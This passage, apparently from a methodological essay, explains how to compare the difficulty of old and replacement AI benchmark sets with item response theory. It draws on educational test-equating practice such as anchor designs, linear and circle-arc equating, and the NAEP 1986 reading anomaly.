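The estimated difficulties are identical, yet the model loses 20 points.

Many evaluators unintentionally centre the difficulties through their priors. Sun and colleagues gave abilities and difficulties the same prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) used that prior for difficulties because it is the default in py-irt, a software package for fitting item response models.

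With such priors on both, the estimated abilities and difficulties always add up to zero when summed together. A fit with 12 models and 500 items has far more difficulties than abilities, so the average estimated difficulty ends up near zero however hard the items are. If a new set is harder by 1 unit, its average estimated difficulty rises by only 0.02, while the average estimated ability of the same 12 models falls by 0.98. An evaluator who looks only at the difficulties will conclude that the sets match and may not notice that every model seems weaker.

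Fixing the average ability at zero works better if the same models take both sets, because any difference in difficulty between the sets then appears in the difficulty estimates. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used this convention to search for wrong answer keys. It fails if different models take each set, since a stronger group of models could make a harder set look the same as an easier one.

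Rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 also makes the scale depend on the easiest and hardest items in each set, whose difficulties are usually the least certain. Sun and colleagues rescaled every benchmark this way. This does no harm in their study, which examines how items are spread within each benchmark, but it means their published difficulties can't be used to decide which of two benchmarks is harder.

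### One fit for both sets

Item difficulties can be compared across the two sets if the same reference models answer both and all the difficulties are estimated in a single fit. The estimates then share one zero, so any overall difference in difficulty shows up as a difference between the sets' averages. The models must not have seen the old items, or those items will look too easy.

Vania, Htut and colleagues did this early and on a large scale in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021). They fitted a single three-parameter item response model to 29 datasets of English-language tasks, treating 18 language models at five stages of training each as 90 test takers. They found that some well-known datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, could barely separate the strong models of the time, while Quoref and HellaSwag still could.

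The link between their datasets was weaker than it looks, though, because they trained each model separately for each dataset, on anywhere from 250 to more than a million examples. The RoBERTa model tested on SNLI was therefore not quite the same as the one tested on Quoref, and a dataset could look easy simply because it came with more training data. Evaluators avoid this problem when they run today's general-purpose models on both sets without further training.

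Half of the table, the models' answers to the old set, may already exist. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a public collection of answers by 444 models to more than 160,000 items, with between 11 and 252 models per dataset. An evaluator could take the old set's answers from OpenEval and run the same models on the new set with the same prompts and settings. An evaluator who can't run any model on both sets has to link the sets another way, for example through shared items.

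A joint fit can still understate the difference, because using one prior centred on zero for all the items pulls the two sets' estimated difficulties towards each other. If 12 models answer each item once, and abilities and difficulties both have a standard deviation of 1, a true gap of 0.3 is estimated at about 0.2. With four attempts per model at each item, the estimate is about 0.27.

### Equal sets with unequal errors

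Even with all the difficulties on one scale, testing whether the two sets' histograms differ can mislead, because each estimated difficulty includes some error, which widens the histogram. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 0.6²) = 1.17. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, that figure is 1.04.

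Such unequal errors can easily arise when one set has fewer answers per item than the other. With abilities and difficulties spread as before, about 15 answers per item give an error of 0.6, and about 60 give an error of 0.3. A new set that 15 models have answered will therefore seem to have more very easy and very hard items than an old set that 60 models have answered, even if the true difficulties have the same distribution.

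Whether a test detects this false difference depends on the test and the number of items. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical distance between two cumulative distributions, which show the share of items below each level of difficulty. Here that distance is only 0.027. With 500 items in each set, the test will seldom detect the difference, but with 10,000 it will wrongly reject the hypothesis of equal difficulty more than 90% of the time. A test that compares the variances directly will do so about 70% of the time with only 500 items in each set.

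The errors can also hide a real difference. A set with a true spread of 1.13 and errors of 0.3 gives the same histogram width as a set with a true spread of 1.0 and errors of 0.6.

Bayesian estimates have the opposite problem. Programs usually report each item's posterior mean, which is closer to the overall mean than the raw estimate is, and gets closer as the data get noisier. In the same example, the reported difficulties would have a spread of 0.86 with the larger errors and 0.96 with the smaller ones. The set with fewer answers now appears to have the narrower spread, and a test for equal distributions will again reject equality for two sets whose true difficulties have the same distribution, if the sets are large enough.

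### A mean and a spread for each set

If the error variance is known, subtracting it from the variance of the estimates leaves the variance of the true difficulties. This is 1.36 − 0.36 = 1.00 in the noisier set and 1.09 − 0.09 = 1.00 in the other.

A *hierarchical model* makes this correction within the joint fit. It treats the difficulties in each set as draws from a bell curve whose mean and spread the program estimates along with everything else:

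difficulty of an old item ~ Normal(μ_old, σ_old)

difficulty of a new item ~ Normal(μ_new, σ_new)

The fit estimates these four numbers directly from the answers, so uncertainty about individual items doesn't inflate the spreads. Because each set has its own mean, the prior no longer pulls the sets together. The evaluator still has to fix the scale's zero point, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

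Similar models already exist in education and AI evaluation. Chen and colleagues explain that many item response models are special cases of generalized linear mixed models, a standard family in statistics, and that extended versions can explain item difficulties through known features of the items. Membership of the old or new set can be such a feature. Keller and colleagues used mixed models to estimate the difficulty of the science questions in GPQA-Diamond from the results of 22 AI models. According to NIST's summary of their report, chemistry questions were harder on the resulting scale than physics and biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimates. The same comparison would work for old and new questions.

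To test whether two sets have the same mean and spread of difficulty, the evaluator fits the model to the table twice, once with a separate mean and spread for each set and once with a single mean and spread for both. If the log-likelihood is more than 3.0 higher with separate values, the evaluator rejects equality at the 5% level. As with average scores, failing to reject doesn't show that the sets match. To show equivalence, the evaluator needs the 90% intervals for μ_new − μ_old and for the ratio of the two spreads to each lie inside a margin chosen in advance.

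If two sets have equal true means, a true spread of 1.0, and estimation errors of 0.6 and 0.3, each set needs about 1,460 items for an 80% chance of showing that the means differ by less than 0.12. This calculation treats the items as draws from a larger supply. For a claim about the average difficulty of these exact items, only the estimation errors count, so about 270 items per set would be enough if the actual averages were equal.

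A mean and spread don't fully describe every distribution. Set B from the earlier example, whose items are at −2 and +2, has the same mean and spread as a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 2. However, a model of ability 1 would score 61% on set B and about 65% on a set whose difficulties follow that bell curve. If the posterior difficulties show separate clusters or a long tail, the evaluator needs a more flexible distribution, such as a mixture of several bell curves, and a measure that compares whole distributions.

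### From a distance in difficulty to points of score

Sun and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far, on average, the items of one set would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the other set. For two sets of the same size, the evaluator sorts each by difficulty, pairs the items in order, and averages the gaps. If the old difficulties are −1, 0 and 1 and the new ones are −0.8, 0 and 1.3, the distance is (0.2 + 0 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.17. For sets of different sizes, the distance is the area between the two cumulative distributions.

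The distance between two sets limits how much the choice of set can affect a comparison of two models. Sun and colleagues consider the performance gap between the models at each level of difficulty. If this gap changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the overall gaps measured on the two sets differ by at most L times the distance between the sets. If the overall gap on one set is larger than this limit, the models must rank in the same order on the other set.

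The same reasoning gives a simpler result for a single model's scores. The slope of the one-parameter curve is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. It is steepest at P = 0.5, where the slope is 1/4. So if two paired items differ in difficulty by d, no model's chance of success can differ between them by more than d/4. Averaging over all the pairs gives

difference in expected score ≤ distance / 4

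Difficulty on this scale is measured in *logits*. A distance of 0.12 logits guarantees that no model's expected scores on the two sets differ by more than 3 points. This holds for models of every ability, including ones that don't exist yet, as long as the one-parameter curve describes them. A direct comparison of scores on a panel gives no such guarantee for models outside the panel.

Guessing makes the curve flatter and high discrimination makes it steeper, so the largest distance an evaluator can allow changes:

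| Largest difference in score | One-parameter curve | With a guessing level of 25% | With a discrimination of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 points | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 3 points | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 5 points | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The limit is often far above the real difference. Sets A and B from the earlier example are 2 logits apart, which allows a difference of 50 points, but no model's scores on them differ by more than about 14 points, because B's easy half partly offsets its hard half. An evaluator with good difficulty estimates can instead calculate the expected score on each set at every ability and report the largest gap. A small distance is still useful as a quick guarantee that expected scores on the two sets are close.

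Chance alone keeps the distance between two sets' difficulty distributions from being very small. Two random sets of 500 items from one pool with a spread of 1.0 are typically about 0.08 logits apart, which guarantees only that a model's expected scores on them differ by at most 2 points. Getting the typical distance down to 0.04 logits takes about 2,100 items in each set.

Estimation error also adds to the distance. The two histograms with spreads of 1.17 and 1.04 are 0.10 logits apart even though the true distributions are identical, and a 3-point guarantee allows only 0.12. Collecting more items doesn't help. Instead, the evaluator can repeatedly draw all the difficulties from the hierarchical model's posterior and calculate the distance for each draw. Each draw has roughly the correct spread, unlike the raw estimates or the posterior averages. If 95% of the distances are below 0.12, the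 sets pass with a margin of 3 points.

The guarantee also requires each item to have the same difficulty for every model. But difficulty can vary between model families and languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines this with translated versions of MMLU.

### Twenty-five benchmarks on a difficulty scale

Sun and colleagues applied their distance to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields. On most of these, 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters attempted each item 4 to 32 times. For four benchmarks whose tasks require tools and many steps, Sun and colleagues used published results from 15 to 66 stronger models.

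They compared each benchmark with a set whose items are spread evenly from its easiest to its hardest. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from an even spread on the rescaled axis. ScienceQA was the furthest, at 0.178, and CORE-Bench Hard the nearest, at 0.036. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 0.164 away. If the gap between two models never changes faster than 50 points per full range of difficulty, their gap on MATH-500 is within about 8 points of their gap on an evenly spread set.

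An uneven spread isn't a fault in itself. For a replacement set, the right target is the old set's distribution, whatever shape it has.

Three of the benchmarks, AIME24, AIME25 and AIME26, are close to a real case of replacement. Each contains 30 problems from one year of the same American mathematics competition, and AI developers have used them one after another. Their distances from an even spread are similar, at 0.077, 0.079 and 0.085. The three years may still differ in difficulty, because Sun and colleagues rescaled each year to its own range. The distributions may also differ in shape, since two sets that are each 0.08 from an even spread can be up to 0.16 from each other. The same 12 models attempted every problem 32 times, so fitting all those answers jointly could show whether one year was harder for them.

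Sun and colleagues also describe two ways to change a benchmark's difficulty distribution. The first takes evenly spaced percentiles of the target distribution, keeps the closest unused item to each, and removes the rest. On eight mathematics benchmarks, this reduced the average distance to an even spread from 0.096 to 0.028. The second, BenchFill, has a language model rewrite existing items until one has the desired difficulty. The chosen items missed their targets by an average of 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

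An evaluator could use either method to match a new set to an old one, but they would need fresh answers to check the result, as with ImageNet. BenchFill picks the best of up to 128 candidates for each target, so part of its reported accuracy is due to chance.

### Too few models, or too many alike

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these methods work on AI data. Educational testers usually have far more test takers and far fewer items than AI evaluators, and the distribution of human abilities is closer to a bell curve. AI models may instead form clusters, such as strong recent models and small older ones.

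Jiang and colleagues used item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks to simulate tables of answers under 18,000 conditions, so they could check estimates against known true values. They compared four fitting methods: the classical one that averages over a population of abilities, MCMC, variational inference, and a neural network like the one in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. The classical tools could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks could give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

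Sun and colleagues are more confident about their panel of 12 models. They removed one model at a time and re-estimated the difficulties, and the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. But each new fit used 11 of the same 12 models, so high correlations were likely. Correlation also can't reveal a shift that affects all items equally.

Large panels can have the same weakness. Paquin and Jain's panel of 1,000 models contained only 869 distinct ones, from 50 combinations of model family and size. Their difficulty estimates from two random halves of the panel had a correlation of 0.992, but both halves contained many of the same families, so this is weak evidence that the estimates would hold for a new family. Land and Bikel instead excluded models whose right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more with another model's, which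 left 114 models.

Small panels also make it hard to tell which curve is right. Sun and colleagues compared the one- and two-parameter curves using a criterion that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. The one-parameter curve did better on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, and on the other four the two-parameter fits had technical problems. Fits with two or three abilities were mostly unstable. These results justify using the simple curve with 12 models, but they don't show that all items discriminate equally well, because 12 models are too few to estimate a separate discrimination for every item. The one-quarter rule assumes equal discrimination, so anyone using it should check the predicted scores against the real ones for models left out of the fit.

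### Items that everyone or no one solves

*On multidimensional item response theory* (2007) notes that the best-fitting value for an item or a student can be plus or minus infinity. This happens whenever all the models solve an item or none do. A prior keeps the estimate finite but then largely determines how extreme it is.

Researchers often limit or remove such items. Vania and colleagues found that 4% of their items had unanimous results, including the roughly 16% of NewsQA items that no model solved. Leaving these items out barely changed the discriminations of the rest. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 of 20,986 items because all the generative models gave the same answer, and restricted the remaining difficulties to between −2 and 2.

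Dropping items that no model solves can be a serious mistake when comparing two sets. Suppose an old set and a new set each have 500 items, with 10 unsolved items in the old set and 50 in the new one, and the remaining items have the same distribution of difficulty. An evaluator who drops the unsolved items will conclude that the sets are equally hard. But a model that solves 80% of the remaining items in each set will score 78.4% on the full old set and 72% on the full new one.

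The evaluator should therefore count the unanimous items in each set before fitting anything. Adding stronger models to the panel can help estimate the difficulty of some items that no model solved, and adding weaker ones can do the same for items that every model solved. Each remaining item can change the expected score only by its share of the set, so ten such items in each set of 500 can add at most 2 percentage points to the difference in expected score.

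### Wrong answer keys

An item whose official answer is wrong looks extremely hard, because good models give the right answer and lose the point. Land and Bikel give an example from a benchmark of preferred responses, where the preferred answer is that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. The two- and three-parameter curves can fit such an item only by giving it a high difficulty or an odd discrimination.

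Land and Bikel use a fourth parameter, a ceiling on the chance of success for even the strongest model. For each item, they compare a curve with a 100% ceiling to one with a zero ceiling. If the zero ceiling fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that the official answer is wrong. If an item is hard but correctly marked, the 100% ceiling should fit better, because the strongest models begin to solve it.

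A language model combined the verdicts of several strong models and classified 95% of the 200 items with the strongest signal as having wrong keys, so the figure measures agreement with other AI models more than with human experts. Counting how many of the ten best models' answers differ from the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%, and doesn't require fitting a curve.

Wrong answer keys can make scores on two sets diverge as models improve. Suppose 5% of the new items have wrong keys, none of the old items do, and the other new items are slightly easier than the old ones. Today's models could then average the same score on both sets. But a future model that answers every question correctly would score 100% on the old set and 95% on the new one.

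## How educational testing equates two forms of an exam

Exam boards have replaced old test sets with new ones for about a century. They build each version of an exam, called a form, to the same specification, but still expect the forms to differ somewhat in difficulty. In *Equating Test Scores (Without IRT)*, written for new statisticians at the US testing organisation ETS, Livingston (2004) explained that, more often than not, some forms turn out harder than others. On one real test, a reported score of 187 required 109 correct answers on one form, 107 on a harder form and 114 on an easier one.

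*Equating* adjusts for the difference in difficulty between two forms at every score, so a new form doesn't have to be exactly as hard as the old one.

The first large testing programme, the Army Alpha intelligence test for US recruits in the First World War, did not adjust scores. According to Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, its makers assigned items to forms at random, compared the forms' difficulties, dropped the forms that didn't match, and treated raw scores on the rest as interchangeable.

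### The requirements

Holland and Dorans set out five requirements in a 2006 handbook chapter that psychometricians still use:

- Both forms measure the same ability.
- Both forms are equally reliable.
- Converting a score from the new form to the old one and back returns the original score (symmetry).
- No test taker has a reason to prefer one form, whatever their ability (equity).
- The conversion comes out the same whichever group of test takers it is estimated from (population invariance).

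Moses adds that test takers must take both forms under the same conditions, including instructions, layout and timing, and that reliability should be high as well as equal. He also reports that some of the most serious practical problems arise when a board estimates a conversion on one group and applies it to another.

If two tests fail these requirements, psychometricians can still *link* them, which supports weaker claims. For example, US colleges use tables that relate scores on two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Dorans recommended making such tables only for tests whose scores correlate at 0.866 or more. At that correlation, knowing one score halves the typical error in predicting the other.

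### Lord's objection

Equity is the hardest requirement to meet. Full equity requires test takers at each level of ability to have the same distribution of scores on both forms after conversion, not just the same average. Lord showed in 1980 that this is possible only if the forms have no measurement error or are already parallel. Real forms always have some error, so only parallel forms can meet the requirement, and they need no conversion.

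Sets A and B from the earlier example show the problem. All of A's items have difficulty 0, while half of B's are at −2 and half at +2. With 100 items in each set, a pass mark of 60 right answers on A converts to 55 on B. A model of ability 0 is expected to score 50% on both, so it should fail. It passes by luck in about 3% of runs on A, but in about 8% on B. A model of ability 1 should pass, and it nearly always does on A, but it fails in about 3% of runs on B.

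B has few items near these models' level, so its scores are bunched together. The conversion has to spread them out, which also magnifies the random errors. A weak model is therefore more likely to pass on B than on A, and a strong one is less likely to. Moving the pass mark on B would reduce one of these differences but increase the other.

Practitioners accept Lord's result but still equate forms. Moses describes the requirements as aspirations for test makers. *A Matter of Indifference* (2019), an article by the US testing consultancy Center for Assessment, calls equity a "tenet" rather than a requirement. The practical answer is to build forms so similar that the remaining adjustment is small.

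Theorists have defined weaker versions of equity. First-order equity requires only that each test taker have the same expected score on both forms after conversion. Second-order equity also requires each test taker's error variance to be the same on both forms. Hanson proved in 1991 that a suitable linear conversion achieves first-order equity if the true scores on the two forms are linearly related. The conversion also achieves second-order equity if the forms are equally reliable.

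### Who takes which form

A difference in average scores between two exam forms could come from the difficulty of the forms or the ability of the people who took them. Exam boards separate these two causes in one of three ways.

In a *single-group design*, everyone takes both forms. This design needs the fewest people because differences in ability cancel out. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate at 0.9 across the forms, 100 people give a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference in averages. But people get tired or learn from the first form, so boards usually *counterbalance* the order, with half the group taking one form first and half taking the other first. This also lets them measure the effect of order.

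In a *random-groups design*, each person takes one randomly assigned form. Boards often hand out the forms alternately along the rows of a room, which tends to make the groups even more alike than simple random assignment would. Nobody takes both forms, so there are no order effects. However, the design needs 1,000 people on each form to match the precision of those 100 people.

The third design is for groups that may differ in ability, such as this year's candidates and last year's. Each group takes its own form, and both take a shared set of items called an *anchor*. If this year's group does better on the anchor, the board attributes the difference to ability and adjusts for it when comparing the forms.

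The anchor should be a small version of the whole exam, with similar content and average difficulty. A long-standing rule is that it should have at least 20 items or 20% of the test. Anchor items that count towards the score should appear in similar positions on both forms. If they sit in a separate section that doesn't count, candidates who recognise it may skip it. The new group then looks weaker than it is, which makes the new form look easier than it is, so the adjustment lowers everybody's score.

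### Mean, linear and equipercentile equating

In a simple case, one group takes both forms. Its scores average 62 on the new form and 58 on the old one, with standard deviations of 12 and 15.

*Mean equating* subtracts 4 points from every new score. This is right if the true scores differ by a constant, the simplest of the relationships Melià described. *Linear equating* also matches the spread:

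old-form equivalent = 58 + (15 / 12) × (new score − 62)

A score of 80 on the new form becomes 80.5, a score of 62 becomes 58, and a score of 40 becomes 30.5. The conversion leaves a score of 78 unchanged and barely changes scores near it, but lowers a score of 40 by 9.5 points.

Linear equating differs from regression, although the two look similar. If the two scores correlate at 0.9, regression predicts a score of 78.3 on the old form for someone who scored 80 on the new one. Predicting back from 78.3 gives 76.6 instead of 80, so regression fails the symmetry requirement. It also pulls every score towards the average, which would give strong candidates a reason to avoid the new form.

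A straight-line conversion can produce scores outside the scale. If both forms are scored out of 100, a perfect score on the new form becomes 105.5 and a zero becomes −19.5. *Equipercentile equating* avoids this by matching ranks. If 30% of the group score below 50 on the new form and 30% score below 43 on the old one, then 50 converts to 43. The conversion can be a curve, so it can handle pairs like sets A and B.

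Equipercentile equating has to estimate each form's whole score distribution, not just its average and spread. In small samples, these distributions have gaps and bumps that would not recur in another group. Statisticians therefore smooth either the distributions or the resulting equating curve, which reduces random error but adds a little bias.

### When the groups differ in ability

An anchor shows that one group is stronger, but the board still has to work out how large a score difference to expect on the full exam. Three standard methods for doing this can give different answers from the same data.

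Say last year's group averaged 62 on the old form and 12 on a 20-item anchor. This year's group averages 69 on the new form and 14 on the anchor. In both groups the standard deviation is 15 on the form and 4 on the anchor, the two correlate at 0.8, and the reliabilities are 0.92 and 0.70. The board needs to know what this year's group would have scored on the old form:

| Method | One anchor point is worth | Estimated average on the old form | The new form looks |
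|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker | 3.0 points | 68.0 | 1.0 point easier |
| Chained linear | 3.75 points | 69.5 | 0.5 points harder |
| Levine | 4.3 points | 70.6 | 1.6 points harder |

The Tucker method uses the slope from regressing form scores on anchor scores. If their correlation is 0.8 and the standard deviations are 15 on the form and 4 on the anchor, the slope is 0.8 × 15 / 4 = 3. Chained equating links the new form to the anchor and then the anchor to the old form, using the ratio of the standard deviations for each link. The Levine method uses the ratio of the standard deviations of true scores, which are scores without measurement error.

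The Tucker method adjusts too little when the anchor is unreliable and the groups differ in average ability. In that case, two candidates with the same anchor score differ in expected ability if they come from different groups. Engstrom and colleagues found the same cause of bias in ImageNet-v2. Levine's correction fixes the Tucker method's error if its assumptions about true scores hold, but these can't be fully checked because neither group took the other's form.

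All three methods agree when the groups have the same anchor results. Moses summarises comparisons of methods when groups differ. Methods that condition on the anchor score, such as Tucker's, had less error when the groups were similar, and chained methods had less error when the groups differed widely. If the methods disagree by more than the evaluator can tolerate, the evaluator needs a better anchor or more similar groups.

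### Linking through item curves

Item response theory offers another route. If a board fits its curves separately to each year's answers, each fit has its own zero and its own unit. The shared items connect the two scales:

ability on the old scale = A × ability on the new scale + B

If three anchor items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the old fit and −1.6, −0.6 and 0.4 in the new one, then A is 1 and B is 0.6. Converting a new item's difficulty to the old scale means adding 0.6, so an estimate of 0.5 becomes 1.1. This conversion restores the difference between the forms that is lost when they are fitted separately.

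Real anchor items never agree this closely, and averaging the gaps can give too much weight to badly estimated items. For example, nine of ten anchor items might agree perfectly while the tenth, a very easy one, has a difficulty of −4 in one fit and −6 in the other. Averaging would shift the scale by 0.2, enough to move some expected scores by 5 points. But a test taker of ability 0 has a 98% chance of solving the tenth item by one estimate and more than 99% by the other, so the disagreement hardly matters.

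In 1983, Stocking and Lord proposed matching curves instead of difficulties. Their method chooses A and B to make the expected total score on the anchor at each ability as similar as possible under the two fits. Haebara's method, from 1980, compares the curves item by item. If one anchor item has become harder and another easier, the two changes can cancel in the total score, but Haebara's method still counts both.

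Once both forms are on one scale, the board can convert a score on the new form to an equivalent score on the old one. It finds the ability at which the expected score on the new form equals that score, then calculates the expected score on the old form at the same ability. For sets A and B, a score of 73% on A corresponds to an ability of 1, at which the expected score on B is 61%.

### Equating as a test of sameness

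If two forms are equally hard, the fitted conversion should be close to the *identity line*, on which every score converts to itself. Statisticians judge how close it is using the *standard error of equating*, which measures how much a converted score would vary across samples of test takers from the same population.

For linear equating with random groups and bell-shaped scores, it is

standard error = old-form SD × √((1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × (1 + z²/2))

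Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who took each form, and z is the score's distance from the new form's average in standard deviations. With 1,000 people per form, the earlier example gives:

| New-form score | Converted score | Difference from identity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 62 | 58.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 30.5 | −9.5 | 1.1 |

At 62 and 40, the differences are far too large to be luck, so the forms aren't equally hard. At 80, the 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to +2.4, so either form could be harder there, or they could be equally hard.

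Exam boards also ask whether a difference would change anyone's reported score. The usual threshold, called a *difference that matters*, is half a unit of the score scale, because smaller differences usually disappear when scores are rounded. Moses warns against applying the threshold rigidly. For example, converted scores of 27.4 and 27.6 differ by only 0.2 but round to 27 and 28.

On an exam out of 100, half a point is a far stricter margin than the 2 to 10 points common in AI studies. With random groups and a standard deviation of 15, showing equivalence within half a point would take about 15,400 people per form for the average score alone. In practice, boards often keep the simpler of two conversions if the estimated difference between them is below the threshold and within sampling error. This is a reasonable way to choose a conversion, but with small samples almost any difference is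 within sampling error.

The standard error of equating treats the items as fixed and the test takers as a sample, so it supports claims only about the two forms being equated.

Errors also accumulate when each form is equated only to the one before. If every step has an independent standard error of 0.7 points, the standard error after ten steps is 2.2 points. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT linked each new form to four old ones to limit this drift. Dorans, Moses and Eignor point out in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* (2010) that a mistake in the conversion can affect every examinee's score.

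### Small samples

With 50 people in each of two random groups, the standard error at the average score in the example is 3 points. If past forms have typically differed by only 2 points, adjusting the scores adds more error than it removes. Leaving the scores unadjusted is called *identity equating*. It doesn't use the data, so it relies on the test writers having made the forms similarly difficult.

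A compromise is to estimate one point on the equating curve from the data and fix the rest by assumption. In *Small-Sample Equating by the Circle-Arc Method*, Livingston and Kim (2008) draw an arc of a circle through three points. They choose the end points in advance, usually the lowest meaningful score and the highest possible score on each form, and estimate only the middle point from the sample.

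In the simplified version in Livingston and Kim (2009), *New Approaches to Equating With Small Samples*, the arc describes the departure from a straight line between the end points. In the example, the end points are 0 and 100 on both forms, and the middle point is a drop of 4 at a score of 62. The circle through these three points has its centre at (50, 292.5) and a radius of about 296.7. The resulting conversions differ from the others mostly at the extremes:

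| New-form score | Identity | Mean | Linear | Circle-arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 96 | 105.5 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 76 | 80.5 | 77.3 |
| 62 | 62 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| 40 | 40 | 36 | 30.5 | 35.9 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −19.5 | 0 |

The arc doesn't account for the difference in spread between the forms. This helps in a small sample, where that difference may be mostly noise. But if the difference is real, as in this example with 1,000 people per form, the arc is about 5 points off at a score of 40.

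In 2014, Livingston wrote in *Equating Test Scores (without IRT), Second Edition* that people who equate tests for a living had not agreed on the best method. Kolen and Brennan's standard textbook covers at least nine methods for cases where the groups taking the two forms differ in ability, and most of them have variants. *The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) therefore compared 69 methods on 1,000 real British and international exams, each taken by at least 5,000 candidates.

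They split each exam into two shorter forms with some items in common and drew samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates per form. They then compared each method's conversion with the one they got from all the candidates. These are the average errors of the best method in each condition, as a percentage of the marks available, when a quarter of each form was shared:

| Candidates per form | Random groups | Groups about 0.4 SD apart | Groups about 0.8 SD apart |
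|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The equating error was larger with 2,000 candidates in very different groups than with 500 in random groups, so the design can matter more than the sample size.

With 50 or 100 candidates, the best methods were mostly those based on the one-parameter curve and odds-transform equating, a new method related to the circle-arc. Both the odds-transform curve and the arc pass through the two ends and the middle, but only the arc can reverse the order of two scores. More complex item response models did well with 500 or more candidates, but with 50 or 100 their conversions were sometimes badly wrong. This supports Sun and colleagues' choice of the one-parameter curve for a panel of 12 models.

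At least one other method consistently did better than identity equating. But Benton and Carroll made their forms by splitting exams at random, and some pairs differed by 8 or 9 marks on average. Identity equating may do better on forms that test writers have carefully matched.

AI panels are often smaller than any of these samples. *Comparison of several small sample equating methods under the NEAT design* (Caglak, 2016) studied samples as small as 10 test takers and included conversions that average an estimated adjustment with no adjustment at all. In the running example, such an average would convert 62 to 60. Averaging reduces the effect of a bad estimate but corrects only half of a real difference.

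A panel of models has a large advantage over a sample of human candidates because every model can take both sets without fatigue. If 12 models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate at 0.98 across the sets, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.9 points, compared with about 6 points if a different random group of 12 took each set.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

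Shared items can give misleading results even when their wording hasn't changed. The best-known case comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey that tracks what US schoolchildren know. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes results that suggested a substantial fall in reading ability among 9- and 17-year-olds since the previous assessment, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds.

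NAEP officials doubted that children's reading had changed so much in two years. They delayed the results, and the report published in 1988 made no comparison with earlier years. A panel of experts concluded that changes in the test's design and administration had caused the drop and may have hurt weaker pupils most. One panellist, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, dissented and argued that the decline was real (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*).

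To check whether reading had really declined between 1984 and 1986, NAEP ran a bridge study. In 1988 it gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to a sample of pupils, according to Education Week (1988). Because the pupils were all tested in the same year, a two-year decline in reading could not explain a difference in scores between the versions. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports the analysis. Zwick (1992) summarised the finding that the apparent drop resulted in part from changes in the order and context of the items.

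In an anchor design, suppose that moving the shared items to a later part of the booklet lowers every pupil's score on them by 5 points. A group of unchanged ability will then score 5 points lower on the anchor, and the equated results will show a decline in ability. Equating methods can't correct for this because they assume that the shared items are as hard as before.

*Context Effects*, part of NAEP's technical documentation, concludes that small changes in context or time pressure can produce unacceptably large errors when measuring small changes over time. It advises presenting the items that measure change in identical forms and under identical conditions. NAEP's new contract also required extensive field tests of any new design. An AI evaluator who puts old items into a new prompt format or combines several in one prompt takes the same risk and can likewise check for it by running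 the same models under both conditions.

### Item banks that change continuously

Some exams no longer have separate forms. The Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, draws each candidate's questions from a bank of tens of thousands of items, and its makers keep adding more. They can refit all the item curves to the full history of answers at every update, but each refit takes more computation than the last, and the data may no longer fit in a computer's memory.

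Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, fit each quarter's data separately and then link the results. They first repeatedly remove the 10% of shared items whose positions fit worst. They then use a version of Haebara's curve matching that gives less influence to shared items with large discrepancies. They repeat the link for 200 draws from the posterior, so the final uncertainty includes the uncertainty of the link.

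Each quarter's estimate for an item combines candidates' answers with a prediction from the item's features, so multiplying the four quarters' estimates together would count the prediction four times. If the prediction has a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1 and each quarter's answers have a precision of 3, each estimate has a precision of 4 and the product has a precision of 16. The correct figure is 13, from four sets of answers and one prediction. Jewsbury and colleagues therefore remove the prediction from each quarter's estimate and put a single combined prediction back.

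The method was compared with a single fit to all the data from four quarters, each with hundreds of thousands of test takers. The two sets of estimated item difficulties correlated at 0.998, and the estimates of test takers' average ability in each quarter differed by at most 0.08 units. The method's reported uncertainties were slightly too small, at 91% to 98% of those from the single fit.

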